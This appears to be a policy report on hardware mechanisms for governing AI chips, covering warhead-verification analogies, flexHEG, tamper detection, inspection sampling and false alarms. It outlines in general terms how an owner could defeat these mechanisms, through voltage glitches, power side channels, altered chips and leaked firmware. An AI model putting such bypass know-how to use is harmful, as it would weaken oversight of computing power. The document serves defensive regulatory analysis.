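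In August 2000, American scientists demonstrated an information barrier to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They measured a classified plutonium weapon component inside a sealed container. The system checked six properties, including whether the amount of plutonium exceeded an agreed minimum, and displayed the results as colored lights. It confirmed the properties without displaying the secret measurements. But the Americans had built the system and ran it in their own laboratory, so the demonstration was a better test of whether the barrier worked than of whether the Russians could trust its results.

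Britain and Norway later developed an information barrier together. In 2009 they rehearsed a dismantlement in Norway, using radioactive cobalt in place of weapon material. Norway played the nuclear-armed host, and Britain, which has nuclear weapons, played the inspectors.

Another approach avoids recording the secret at all. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed sending neutrons through a warhead and counting how many reach each detector on the other side. Before the test, the host secretly preloads each detector with a count chosen so that all the detectors finish with the same total.

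Suppose a genuine warhead would let 3,000 neutrons reach one detector and 1,000 reach another. The host preloads the detectors with 2,000 and 4,000, so both finish at about 5,000. The inspectors see the same total at both detectors and learn nothing about the warhead's shape. If a dummy lets 3,500 neutrons reach the first detector, the total there rises to 5,500, and the inspectors can tell that the object isn't a genuine warhead.

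The host might cheat by choosing preloads that hide the dummy. To prevent this, the inspectors test the object alongside a warhead they already accept as genuine, and randomly decide which set of preloaded detectors to use on each. Preloads that hide the dummy would make the genuine warhead look wrong if the inspectors used them on it. The method therefore needs a genuine warhead for comparison, which the inspectors might choose at random from a deployed missile.

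Philippe and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. They used arrangements of metal cubes instead of warheads, and detectors containing tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The detectors have no electronics in which to hide a Trojan. The system detected differences between arrangements, and when two matched, it revealed neither their shape nor their materials. This is strong evidence for the principle, but a test with cubes leaves out most of the difficulty of working with real warheads.

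In *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) addressed the problem of trusting a chip by building a prototype information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in early Apple computers. Its few thousand transistors are large enough to examine under a microscope, and nobody in the 1970s could have planned to sabotage an arms inspection decades later.

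An AI chip can't offer either assurance. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, more than ten million times as many. Both sides are also present while a warhead detector runs, which takes hours at most, whereas a governance mechanism would run for years with only the chip's owner present. And a detector can only leak information or give a false result, while an operating license can also stop the owner's machines.

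### Designs for mutual trust in AI chips

The warhead work suggests using a small, separate device for the part that both sides have to trust. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would similarly use an enclosed second processor. Both sides would have to understand this processor in detail, but most of the AI chip's trade secrets could remain protected.

Ansari reports that the 2025 flexHEG paper recommends existing open-source designs for the processor, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Companies have already manufactured chips based on OpenTitan. Anyone can search these designs for backdoors, which an owner can't do with Nvidia's. The open-source designs could still need substantial changes to supervise an AI chip, and Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance would suffer if all the chip's data had to pass through such a processor.

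A published design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Dorschel and colleagues sabotaged Ibex, the processor core that OpenTitan uses, by changing its layout, and reading the source code would not have revealed the change. A separate security processor doesn't need an AI chip's speed, so it can at least use an older manufacturing process. Chips made with older processes were easier to check in the 2023 imaging experiment.

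Random selection could help here too. Before installation, the owner's government and the regulator could each take apart a random sample of the security processors and compare it with a design they already had, so neither would need to reveal a secret. This would work much less well for the AI chip itself, since Nvidia would have to give a foreign laboratory its most valuable design. Someone could also tamper with the remaining processors after the samples were taken, so both sides would need to guard or seal them until installation.

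Unpredictability also matters when inspecting owners. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's March 2026 text refers to "periodic" inspections, which could give a smuggler time to prepare. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound because inspectors who announce their visits may see only what the owner wants them to see.

Even if a processor is manufactured perfectly, someone still controls what it does. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo that helped start this line of work, proposes that several parties sign the rules the processor enforces, and that the processor reject new firmware unless enough of them have signed. The Clipper chip also split its keys, but between two agencies of the same government, which gave foreign buyers no reassurance.

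The number of signatures needed to renew an expiring license matters a great deal. If the United States and China must both sign every renewal, either can shut down the other's chips by refusing. If either signature is enough, each can license its own chips for any use. If a third country joins them and any two signatures are enough, neither rival can stop or approve anything alone, but the third country decides every dispute, so both rivals have a reason to pressure it. A treaty could require all three signatures to change the rules but only one to renew a license under the existing rules. This would protect owners from a sudden shutdown, but the regulator could no longer stop a chip by withholding its signature.

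The memo's design is also meant to limit what the regulator learns. The processor would enforce rules locally, such as a maximum size for training runs, by blocking work that broke them. It could do this without a central register of chips or location reports, so a flexHEG chip wouldn't have to send the signal that the Chinese regulator objected to in 2025. In this respect, the processor acts as an information barrier. The memo argues that this could remove the need for human inspections. That seems too optimistic, because an owner who distrusts the supplier would still want experts to inspect the processor before it was installed.

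The enforcement measures could also frighten honest owners. The memo suggests permanently disabling a chip if it detects tampering, perhaps with nanothermite, which burns at a very high temperature. In one version, the nanothermite would ignite when the power failed, so the chip would need a battery and perhaps a power supply during shipping. A dead battery could then destroy a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars, and a saboteur might destroy a whole cluster by imitating an attack on it.

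Most of the flexHEG design is still a proposal. The memo rated its components between levels 2 and 6 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a system proven in use. The target was convincing prototypes at level 7 or above by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still listed hardware metering, which flexHEG would provide, as having no working prototype.

The largest gap concerns the supplier. The *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* memo leaves out how to secure manufacturing, including factory inspections and tracking components between plants. Its protections guard against an owner who might tamper with the chip, so the Chinese regulator's question to Nvidia would remain unanswered. The warhead researchers built devices to address both sides' fears and tested them on metal cubes, cobalt and one real weapon component. There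 is no public record of rival governments doing the same with an AI chip's security processor.

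## Which defense methods still work when the owner is the adversary

A defense method can help against a hostile owner only if someone else can operate it and it doesn't depend on keeping the attacker away from the chip. A few of the Pentagon's methods meet both conditions and can be used almost unchanged. Others use sound techniques but must be applied to different people or a different stage of the chip's life. A method fails if it relies on the owner's honesty or on a secret the owner can read out of the chip.

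### Grading an attack by someone who already has the chip

A regulator can grade a system by the harm its failure would cause, as a weapon's program office does in defense. The harm might be a secret training run rather than a failed radar.

The regulator should grade whole clusters rather than individual chips. In NSA's scheme, a component drops to a lower level if its failure would barely affect the system. Any single chip in a cluster of 10,000 fits that description, so applying the rule literally would give every chip weaker protection. Yet an owner who has defeated one chip's protections can usually repeat the attack on the rest. NSA's rule about connected components also applies, so the firmware and network card that can reach a secret key would mostly need the same level as the key.

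NSA wrote its five threat criteria mainly with the supply chain in mind, and the August 2026 guides on custom chips address threats during development and manufacturing, according to ExecutiveGov. But NSA's definition of access also covers access to a chip "in the field", which could include access by a hostile owner. This report therefore makes its own application of the criteria to that case. Suppose the owner wants to copy the secret key that a chip uses in location checks, so that he can move the chip unnoticed.

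Gaining access is normally a large part of the difficulty of an attack. A saboteur has to get someone into a design office or a factory, and NSA counts the risk of exposure as part of that difficulty. The owner got access when he bought the chip. He needs no accomplice at the factory, and he can work on the chip for years. Access is easier for him than for any attacker on NSA's scale, which starts with one who still has to get in through an internet connection or an employee.

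The technology an attack requires still matters when the owner is the attacker. NSA's first level includes published academic research and laboratory equipment used as intended. If someone can recover the key by measuring the chip's power consumption with standard tools, the attack belongs at that level. Ansari thinks well-funded groups outside government can already carry out such attacks on small signature circuits with commercially available tools. If the owner has to open the package and probe wires at a scale so fine that nobody has publicly done it, the attack belongs at the second or third level. The owner also needs the chip to keep working, because a key obtained by destroying it would only let him sign false reports about a chip he can no longer use.

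The owner's investment also matters, and it depends on how many chips he wants to move. Suppose developing the attack takes 5 person-years, and each chip then takes two weeks of a technician's time in a 50-week working year.

| Keys extracted | Total effort | NSA level for investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5 person-years | First (up to about 6) |
| 100 | 9 person-years | Second (up to 50) |
| 1,000 | 45 person-years | Second |
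| 10,000 | 405 person-years | Third |

If all the chips shared one key, the owner would need only the first row, so each chip must have its own.

NSA's last two criteria, value of the effect and targetability, measure how useful the attack is, and the owner has the advantage on both. A copied key completely defeats the location check on that chip, so the value of the effect is at the top of the scale. Targetability is high because the owner chooses the chip and the day, and can practice on spares until the method works. A saboteur at a factory, by contrast, may never find out where his altered chips ended up.

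So the grade depends almost entirely on technology and investment, and NSA's labels for investment can mislead a regulator because they are based on a state's budget. At an assumed $300,000 per work-year, the 405 years in the last row would cost about $120 million. That is 40% of the price of 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, and a secret project with a billion dollars could afford it. The regulator can still use the grading method, but has to set the cost of access to zero and compare the other costs with the owner's budget.

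### What a regulator can do before the sale

Accrediting a chip's suppliers does not restrain its owner. But a regulator depends heavily on the few suppliers that load each chip's secret key, sign its firmware and issue its licenses. An employee who copied 10,000 location keys as the factory loaded them would save the owner all 405 person-years of work.

A regulator would do better to accredit every company and department that handles a key than to accredit companies by manufacturing step, as the Pentagon does. For the other steps, it could examine the manufacturing record. Rambus describes the 2026 guide on custom chips as a framework for cases that accredited trust doesn't cover, and an AI chip from a commercial foundry in Taiwan is one of those cases. Under a treaty, both sides would also have to accept the accrediting body.

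A regulator could require that only vetted technicians open the servers in a data center. This would help against an employee who steals chips for himself, but not against a company that orders its technicians to tamper with the hardware. Accreditation must apply to suppliers instead, and even then it mostly protects the regulator from those who are careless or corrupt.

Design review remains more useful when the owner is the adversary. Between December 2022 and June 2023, NSA published a review process for licensed circuit blocks at each of its three levels. Such a review usually checks whether a block does anything that isn't in its specification. A regulator needs this too, because a saboteur could hide a way around the license check in one of these blocks.

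The regulator's reviewers would also have to check whether someone with physical access to the chip could make a block malfunction even if it contains no Trojan. Suppose a block compares a license's signature with the correct value once and unlocks the chip if they match. If the owner makes the supply voltage dip at the moment of the comparison (a voltage glitch), the circuit may register a match when there is none. The designer can make this attack harder by repeating the comparison several times and adding a circuit that detects abnormal voltages.

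Ansari lists other attacks that reviewers should look for. The owner might rearrange a computation to avoid the parts of the chip that the mechanism controls, aim a laser at a circuit, or deduce a secret from the chip's power use. Review won't catch everything. Intel's SGX, a feature that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, had a series of published weaknesses that Ansari calls cautionary. One attack, Plundervolt, worked by lowering the processor's voltage.

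O'Gara and colleagues suggest mathematically proving how the most critical software would behave under attack, but they consider it infeasible to do this for every component in every situation. This is a good reason to keep the part that needs proof small. Design review still works when the owner is the adversary if the chipmaker will share the design and the reviewers also consider attacks by the owner.

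Acceptance tests run by the owner fail when the owner is the adversary. In defense purchasing, the buyer checks the goods before using them, and NSA's *Press Releases & Statements* page lists guidance on acceptance testing from September 2023. A radar's owner wants to find a faulty chip, but an AI chip's owner who discovers that its meter undercounts benefits from the fault and has no reason to report it.

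The regulator can instead run its own tests before the sale. It could record each chip's public key, confirm that an expired license stops the chip, and store the timing fingerprint that Tee and Happel's method requires. But these tests wouldn't show what happened to the chip after the sale. Testing would still be useful to the owner, who may want to look for features that could harm him, as the Chinese government did with the H20.

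### Samples, registers and matching parts

Cutting chips open works for a defense program because the program picks samples from its own stock and wants to find a bad one, and because a sabotaged mask affects every chip made from it. An owner who alters finished chips with a focused ion beam does so one at a time and knows which ones he altered. If he also chooses the samples, the inspectors will see only unaltered chips.

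The inspectors must therefore choose the chips themselves, on site and with little warning, from a complete list of what should be there. They must also know what an unaltered chip looks like, which again requires the manufacturer's help. Ansari describes a proposed four-level framework for auditing AI companies whose highest level includes short-notice visits and destructive tests of hardware samples. Its proponents think that level is not yet technically or organizationally feasible. Inspectors must sample from the owner's racks instead of the factory's output, which is much harder. Sampling before delivery is still useful as a check on the supplier.

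The complete list of chips would come from a register. In defense assurance, a chain of custody records who held a chip at each step, so that nobody can swap or alter it unnoticed on the way to its owner. The chain ends when the owner signs for the delivery and his own guards take over, but a regulator's doubts begin at that point.

A register of AI chips would follow each chip from the factory to its destruction, which Ansari compares to the way nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips with fine enough features to be relevant, so the early entries would be fairly easy to collect. Customs data could also reveal suspicious flows through third countries, and Ansari rates this analysis as usable now.

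The later entries in the register need evidence from someone besides the owner. If the owner reports that a chip has burned out and the regulator deletes its entry, he can keep a working chip that officially no longer exists. If the regulator leaves the entry open and the chip really has failed, its key could give a smuggled chip a legal identity. An inspector therefore has to see the failed chip, match it to its entry and destroy it.

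Unique identities can also tie a machine's parts together, which O'Gara and colleagues call component pairing. The parts compare identifiers at startup and won't run in a combination that hasn't been approved. Reports in November 2023 described assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centers. Pairing could stop someone from moving a processor from one board to another. It would also stop an honest technician from replacing a failed memory module, unless the manufacturer or the regulator could approve the new combination. When the owner is the adversary, custody and identity checks must cover the years after delivery instead of the trip to the owner.

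### Hiding and locking the design

Some defense programs protect a chip by preventing the factory from understanding it. The GPS receiver program did this by adding the military features only after manufacture. In logic locking, a related technique, designers add circuits that scramble the chip's results unless it holds a secret key, which the owner loads after delivery. The factory can build extra copies, but they don't work properly without the key.

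This protection is strongest when the attacker never gets a finished chip with the key inside, but the owner of an AI cluster has thousands of them. He can give a working chip any inputs he likes and compare its outputs with those that different keys would produce. He can also photograph its circuits. He has enough chips to ruin a few along the way, and whatever he learns about the design applies to every copy.

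Hiding or locking the design does not protect a mechanism from the chip's owner. Secrecy also creates a political problem, since a hidden meter would be a backdoor. An operating license works better because the regulator keeps the signing key.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest variety as an alternative to secrecy. If designers build parts of a mechanism in reconfigurable logic, different chips can contain different versions, and an attack on one version works on only a fraction of the chips. New generations of chips also limit an attack's reach if each one fixes the weaknesses found in the last. But engineers would have to test every version, and a mistake in any of them would give the owner a weakness to exploit.

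### What anti-tamper would mean for an AI chip

Anti-tamper methods are designed for cases where the person holding the device may be hostile, so they aren't undermined when the owner is the adversary. However, O'Gara and colleagues report that engineers haven't extensively tested their many anti-tamper techniques on the kind of high-performance chips that train AI models.

A sensing enclosure has to detect tampering before the intruder reaches anything valuable. The wire mesh in some commercial security modules does this for a small box. For a larger space, such as a whole server, researchers have tried radio. Two antennas inside the case measure how radio waves travel between them. Even a thin metal probe changes the reflections, so a processor compares the result with a measurement taken when the machine was known to be intact.

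Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tested this on a working desktop computer. They drilled a grid of holes in the lid and had a robot push a 0.3 mm thick needle 20 mm deep through them at 250 positions. They set the alarm threshold at the largest deviation measured without the needle, so false alarms were impossible in the test itself. With a signal bandwidth of 7 GHz, the system detected every insertion.

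A signal that wide overlaps with frequencies that governments reserve for other uses. When the researchers narrowed it to 20 MHz, the system missed 193 of the 250 insertions (77.2%). They then used a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case, each of which could reflect the signal in two ways. Across 50 random settings of the panel, the share of missed insertions at one frequency ranged from 36% to 70%. The researchers conclude that a well-tuned panel can make a 20 MHz signal practical and reduce the disturbance from moving fans.

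The panel also addresses a weakness in the original radio design, which relied on the attacker not knowing how his probe would change the signal. This matters a great deal for AI chips, because someone who owns a thousand identical servers can find out by experimenting on one of them. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who can copy the machine and transmit false signals but doesn't know the panel's current setting. In an AI server, that setting would also have to be kept secret from the owner.

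These results are promising, but they come from a desktop computer with the measuring instrument outside the case. An AI server has powerful fans or moving coolant, and its temperature changes with its workload, so the radio reflections would probably vary more. A threshold that fits one set of measurements perfectly may also produce false alarms on another set.

Publicly reported results for AI hardware itself are much more limited. An undated team profile on PL Network says that the team has demonstrated prototypes of "tamper-proof compute hardware", including at an event called the AI Security Forum, but gives no test results. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for AI chips that protect a model even when someone physically attacks the hardware. This is a requirement rather than a product, and it is meant to protect the owner's models from thieves. The standard also calls for shielded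 racks and for double-door entrances that stop intruders from following staff inside. A regulator might benefit from the chips, but not from site security run by the owner's staff.

### Erasure, heat and repair

When the enclosure detects an intruder, the effect depends on which key it erases. If it erases the location key, the owner can't use that key to lie about where the chip is, but the chip can still compute. If it erases a key that the chip needs to start, the chip stops working. The owner might get around this with an unencrypted copy of the startup software, and one leaked copy could work for every chip of that model.

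O'Gara and colleagues list harsher responses, such as blowing fuses inside the chip, deleting the calibration data that its connections depend on, or releasing acid onto the silicon. They also suggest wiring several defenses together so that each can trigger the others, which would prevent an attacker from studying them one by one.

These protections have to fit around a chip that may give off about a kilowatt of heat. If the protective mesh sits between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure surrounds the cooler too, it needs openings for air or pipes for liquid, through which an attacker may be able to insert a probe. O'Gara and colleagues therefore treat cooling as part of the security problem.

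Repair, however, is easier with a casing around each chip, because technicians can replace the parts around the chip without opening the casing. The chipmaker has to design that casing in from the start. A casing around a whole rack is easier to add, but technicians would have to open it to replace anything inside. Suppose a rack holds 72 chips and each has a 2% chance of failing in a year. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98^72, or about 77%, so most racks would need opening every year. The owner could leave failed chips in place and buy spares, or wait for someone the regulator trusts to open the casing and reseal it. A radio system would also need a new reference measurement after each repair, supervised by someone the regulator trusts.

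The response to a tamper alarm should depend on how often the sensors are wrong. A false alarm wastes a visit if it only calls an inspector, but it costs the owner tens of thousands of dollars if it destroys the chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that even a small rate of false alerts could disrupt training in a cluster of thousands of chips. Anti-tamper methods still work in principle when the owner is the adversary, but nobody has publicly shown that a strong version can protect an AI chip at full power for years.

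### Tamper evidence or strong resistance

A regulator who can't rely on a self-destructing enclosure can settle for detecting tampering afterward. Inspectors would put a seal on each server, perhaps a coating with a random pattern of flecks, photograph it, and check it against the photograph at each later visit. A seal needs no battery and can't destroy anything by mistake.

Ansari, who favors this approach, expects a state's attack on its own chips to leave traces. Inspectors might find them in broken seals, the cross-section of a chip, or a register that no longer matches what is in the racks. Ansari considers physical inspection usable now, though it takes a lot of labor and can't monitor a data center continuously.

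The system described in the working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on people at the site. It requires guards, access controls and inspections to ensure that monitoring devices are correctly wired and installed, without deep inspection of the silicon. It could in principle use off-the-shelf parts and work with existing AI chips.

Guards and inspectors make access difficult again, restoring the obstacle from NSA's list that ownership had removed. If an inspector may arrive on any day, the owner can't leave a hundred servers in pieces in a laboratory for a month. A forum comment, *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs*, describes AI chips kept in something like a military base. There, the anti-tamper protection doesn't have to work every time, technicians can maintain the machines, and even slowing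 an attacker down is valuable. Noticing the breach matters most. But this argument concerns a thief who breaks into a site that the defender controls. It helps a regulator only if some of the guards or sensors at the owner's site are under the regulator's control.

Whether tamper evidence is enough depends on what the owner stands to lose and how fast the regulator can act. If the owner fears discovery, the threat of a penalty may provide most of the deterrence. For example, if cheating would earn the owner $50 million and exposure would cost $500 million, inspections deter cheating even with imperfect seals, as long as the owner thinks the chance of being caught is above 10%.

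An openly adversarial owner doesn't care about exposure, so the regulator has to stop him before he finishes. Suppose he needs *B* days to break the protection and *U* days of forbidden use to get what he wants. If inspectors come every *D* days and the regulator takes *R* days to act on what they find, it will always be in time only if

*D* + *R* < *B* + *U*.

If inspections are monthly and the regulator takes a month to act, it needs at most 60 days to respond. The owner needs 100 days, ten to break the seals and 90 for the training run, so the regulator can act in time. With inspections every six months, the regulator could need 210 days, which is too late. Stronger packaging increases *B*, giving the regulator more time, so resistance and inspection support each other.

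The inequality doesn't help if the regulator can't act. O'Gara and colleagues expect governance mechanisms to be most valuable where legal remedies can't be trusted, but there a broken seal may lead only to a protest. Nuclear inspection, which Ansari uses as a model, has the same limit. North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors in December 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. A trained AI model is even harder to deal with afterward than a bomb, because its owner can copy it in minutes.

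Tamper evidence also has a technical weakness that is easy to miss in the nuclear comparison. An owner who measures a chip's power use from outside the casing may learn its key without breaking any seal. The inspector would find the seals intact, but the location check would be worthless. A regulator who relies on seals therefore also needs the chip to resist such attacks, at least in the small circuit that holds the key. O'Gara and colleagues suggest extending FIPS 140, the US government's standard for security modules, to cover this kind of leak in AI hardware.

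Strong resistance is therefore the better goal wherever inspectors can't go or governments can't respond, but it will take longer to achieve. According to Ansari, the designers of the flexHEG processor expect that a high standard of physical security "could take several years" and that early versions may have to compromise.

Seals, signed firmware and occasional inspections should be enough for an established cloud company under its own government's laws. A shell company that might disappear with the chips calls for frequent inspections and packaging that can resist attack for longer than the time between inspections. Tamper evidence also suits a state that has signed a treaty and wants to stay in it, as long as inspectors keep their access. If a state no longer cares about exposure, only strong tamper resistance combined with expiring licenses would still have a direct effect, and no public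 test shows that the resistance would hold. Until a test shows that, refusing to sell the chips to such a state is safer than relying on a mechanism inside them.

### The verdicts

| Method | Who operates it in defense | What a hostile owner changes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading by consequence and attack cost | The weapon's program office, under NSA guidance | Access costs nothing, and one attack can serve a whole cluster | Carries over |
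| Supplier accreditation | A defense agency | The main adversary is no longer a supplier, but suppliers still handle the keys | Must be redirected to whoever handles keys, firmware and licenses |
| Review of designs and licensed blocks | The buyer's engineers | Honest circuits also have to withstand someone with the chip on a workbench | Carries over, with more attacks to check |
| Destructive inspection of samples | The owner's laboratory | The owner knows which chips he has altered and may choose the samples | Must be redirected to chips that inspectors choose on site |
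| Chain of custody and unique identities | Suppliers and the owner | The last person in the chain is the adversary | Must be redirected to the years after delivery |
| Hiding or locking the design | The designer and the owner | The attacker has working chips with the key inside | Fails |
| Acceptance tests by the owner | The owner | He gains from the faults he finds | Fails; the regulator has to test before the sale |
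| Anti-tamper | The designer, with inspectors where seals are used | Little in principle, but the chip is much hotter and more numerous, and needs repair | Carries over, but unproven on AI chips |

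## Number of chips and tolerance for lost performance

The Pentagon buys many kinds of custom chips in small numbers, while AI companies buy a few kinds by the hundred thousand. This difference in volume affects what inspectors can find and determines how much a false alarm or a slight loss of speed matters.

### How many chips each side buys

Military and aerospace chips were worth between $6.84 billion and $25 billion in 2023, according to ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge*. The whole chip market was worth $526.8 billion, so their share was between 1.3% and 4.7%. That share has probably fallen since. Gartner (2026) forecasts total chip revenue of $1.6 trillion for 2026, about double the 2025 figure, with AI data centers accounting for 36.5% of the 2026 total. If military and aerospace sales were still $25 billion, they would make up about 1.6% of that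 total.

Revenue is a poor guide to the number of chips. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* forecasts that fewer than 20 million generative-AI chips will bring in about half of the industry's revenue in 2026. The industry sold about 1.05 trillion chips in 2025, at an average price of 74 cents. Deloitte gives the AI share as roughly 0.2% of all chips, but its own figures work out to about 0.002%.

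The Pentagon's custom chip orders are what the National Academies call low-volume and high-mix, meaning many different designs and few copies of each. Some orders are so small that a foundry prints several projects' designs on one wafer to split the cost of the masks. But the off-the-shelf parts that fill most military systems come from the same huge production runs as everyone else's.

For AI chips, the best public count comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates sales from company accounts and analysts' reports. Its January 2026 figures for five large designers add up to about 7.7 million chips in the first nine months of 2025. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for one Amazon chip by about 1.1 million, some of them sold in 2024, so 7 million is a better figure. At that pace, full-year sales would have been a little under 10 million. Epoch AI's *What you need to know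 about AI chips* estimates that the five designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips in total by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. These numbers are rough, and the high end of most of Epoch AI's ranges is about twice the low end, according to its *AI Chip Sales*.

Sales kept growing in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second.

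A treaty that limits or registers chips would need to define what counts as one chip, because the ambiguity can cause a factor-of-two error. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) reports a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped 6 million units of its Blackwell generation in four quarters. Epoch AI explains that Huang was counting pieces of silicon, and that each Blackwell chip has two in one package, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million chips. Huang also expected 20 million units of the new generation, which would be 10 million chips if he counted them the same way.

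Buyers install many of these chips in large groups. O'Gara and colleagues say that training a leading model typically uses more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s, and the biggest sites can hold several times as many. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts and a data center draws about twice as much power as its chips, so a one-gigawatt site could run about 500,000 chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that 86 sites hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Inspectors could reach a large share of this computing power by visiting relatively few places, whereas the chips in weapons are spread across aircraft, ships and depots around the world.

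### Inspecting a sample

Suppose an owner has altered a fraction *f* of the chips in a fleet. Inspectors pick chips at random and recognize every altered one they examine. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they need to check

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*)

chips, which is roughly 3 divided by *f*. If the owner has altered 1% of the chips, they need 299. If he has altered 0.1%, they need 2,995.

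The formula leaves out fleet size because it assumes an unlimited supply of chips. In a real fleet, each chip that the inspectors find unaltered makes the next one slightly more likely to be altered, so they can stop a little sooner. The difference matters only when the fleet is small.

| Chips in the fleet | Checks needed if 1% are altered | Checks needed if 0.1% are altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 258 | 950 |
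| 10,000 | 294 | 2,588 |
| 100,000 | 298 | 2,950 |
| 1,000,000 | 299 | 2,990 |

Going from 10,000 chips to a million adds only five checks in the 1% column. A pollster needs about as many interviews in a large country as in a small one for the same reason.

Large fleets benefit most when an inspection destroys the chip. A defense program with 1,000 custom chips would have to cut open a quarter of them to get the same confidence that a cluster of 100,000 gets from cutting open 298, or 0.3%. At Epoch's estimated price of $37,000 for an Nvidia B200, those 298 chips would cost about $11 million, compared with $3.7 billion for the whole cluster. Checking seals destroys no chips and would be much cheaper.

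However, a regulator may care more about the number of altered chips than about their share of the fleet. If an owner needs 1,000 altered chips and has a fleet of 100,000, he must alter 1% of it, and inspectors need 298 checks to have a good chance of catching him. If his fleet has a million chips, they need 2,990. A bigger fleet therefore makes a fixed number of altered chips harder to find, even though it makes a given percentage easier to check.

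If 299 random chips all pass, the regulator can be fairly confident that the owner has altered less than 1% of its chips. But 1% of the 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 is 200,000, enough for the kind of training run O'Gara and colleagues describe. Finding at least one of 10,000 altered chips among 20 million with the same confidence would take about 6,000 random checks. An international inspectorate could probably do that many if it had a complete list of the chips and access to all of them.

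The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every altered chip they examine and that they sample from every site. If they recognize only half of the altered chips they examine, they need 598 checks instead of 299. If the owner keeps all the altered chips at one of 86 sites and the inspectors visit ten sites at random, they have about a 12% chance of visiting that site, however many chips they check at each one.

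Random sampling can't find chips that aren't on the list, because inspectors can't select a chip they don't know about. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s' worth of computing power into China by the end of 2025. Sampling in declared data centers can't find any of it, whether the sample is random or chosen by the owner.

### False alarms

False alarms from tamper sensors become harder to handle as the number of chips grows. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of a false alarm each year. A weapons program with 1,000 protected chips would get ten false alarms a year and could investigate each one properly. A cluster of 100,000 chips would get 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. If all 20 million AI chips had the sensor, there would be almost 550 a day.

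The damage depends on what each alarm does to the chip and the work running on it. If each alarm in the cluster stops a single chip for two days, the owner loses 2,000 chip-days out of 36.5 million in a year and would hardly notice. But in a large training run the chips exchange results at every step, so one stopped chip can hold up all the others until a spare takes over and the software reloads its last saved state. If that takes ten minutes, the cluster loses about 27 minutes a day, or 1.9% of its time. If it takes an hour, the cluster loses 11%. If the sensor destroys the chip, the owner loses $37 million worth of B200s a year without having done anything wrong.

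Frequent false alarms also protect cheats. If an owner tampers with ten chips in a year and every one sets off its alarm, the regulator gets 1,010 alarms, of which 1% are genuine. Its staff would soon assume that an alarm means a faulty sensor. Reducing the false alarms in this cluster to one a month would require a sensor that goes off by mistake on only 0.012% of chips a year, about one-eightieth of the rate in the example.

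The regulator could instead look for unusual patterns. With an average of 2.7 false alarms a day, ten or more on the same day would happen by chance only about once in five years, so an owner who opened ten chips in one day would stand out. But the owner could avoid notice by opening one a day. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent, but a cooling failure could set off a whole row of sensors together.

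Monitoring from outside has an error rate too. According to Ansari, no published study reports how often detecting AI training from power use mistakes other work for training. Until someone measures this, a regulator can't estimate how many data centers it would investigate by mistake.

### One flaw in every chip

Random sampling is meant to find chips that differ from the rest, so a bigger sample doesn't help with a design flaw that every chip shares. Finding that flaw depends on whether inspectors know what to look for, and if they do, one chip would be enough.

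A flaw in a chip becomes more valuable to an attacker as more of the chips are sold. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had shipped about 940,000 B300 chips by October 2025. Suppose it costs $50 million to find a way around a mechanism shared by every chip of a given model, and almost nothing to repeat the attack. That works out to $50,000 per chip for a defense order of 1,000 chips, but only about $53 per chip for all the B300s. No single owner has that many chips to unlock, but whoever found the flaw could sell the method to others.

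A flaw is also harder to repair when it affects more chips. If new firmware can't fix it, the only complete remedy is to replace the chips, which would cost about $40 billion at Epoch's figure of $43,000 each. A weapons program with 1,000 flawed chips might be able to replace them all during scheduled maintenance.

The Pentagon's variety of chip designs gives it some protection, because a saboteur who plants a Trojan in one custom chip has to start again for the next design. Most military systems lose this advantage, though, because they share popular commercial parts. AI chips come in so few models that one flaw could affect a substantial part of the world's computing power.

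### When a weapon can use a slower chip

Many weapons use old chips because nothing newer fits. Aviation Week's *How Aerospace Can Improve Its Supply Of Semiconductors* reports that repairing systems designed decades ago requires chips from the same era, which manufacturers often can't produce profitably.

Old chips are often fast enough, too. A radar processor has to finish its calculations before the next batch of signals arrives, and finishing twice as early doesn't make the radar any better. If the processor has time to spare, the designer can use that time to encrypt data or repeat a calculation as a check without the crew noticing.

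The Pentagon's security rules have also kept it on older manufacturing processes. The National Academies say the department can't get a chip that is both "trusted" and the most advanced as long as foreign companies lead in manufacturing.

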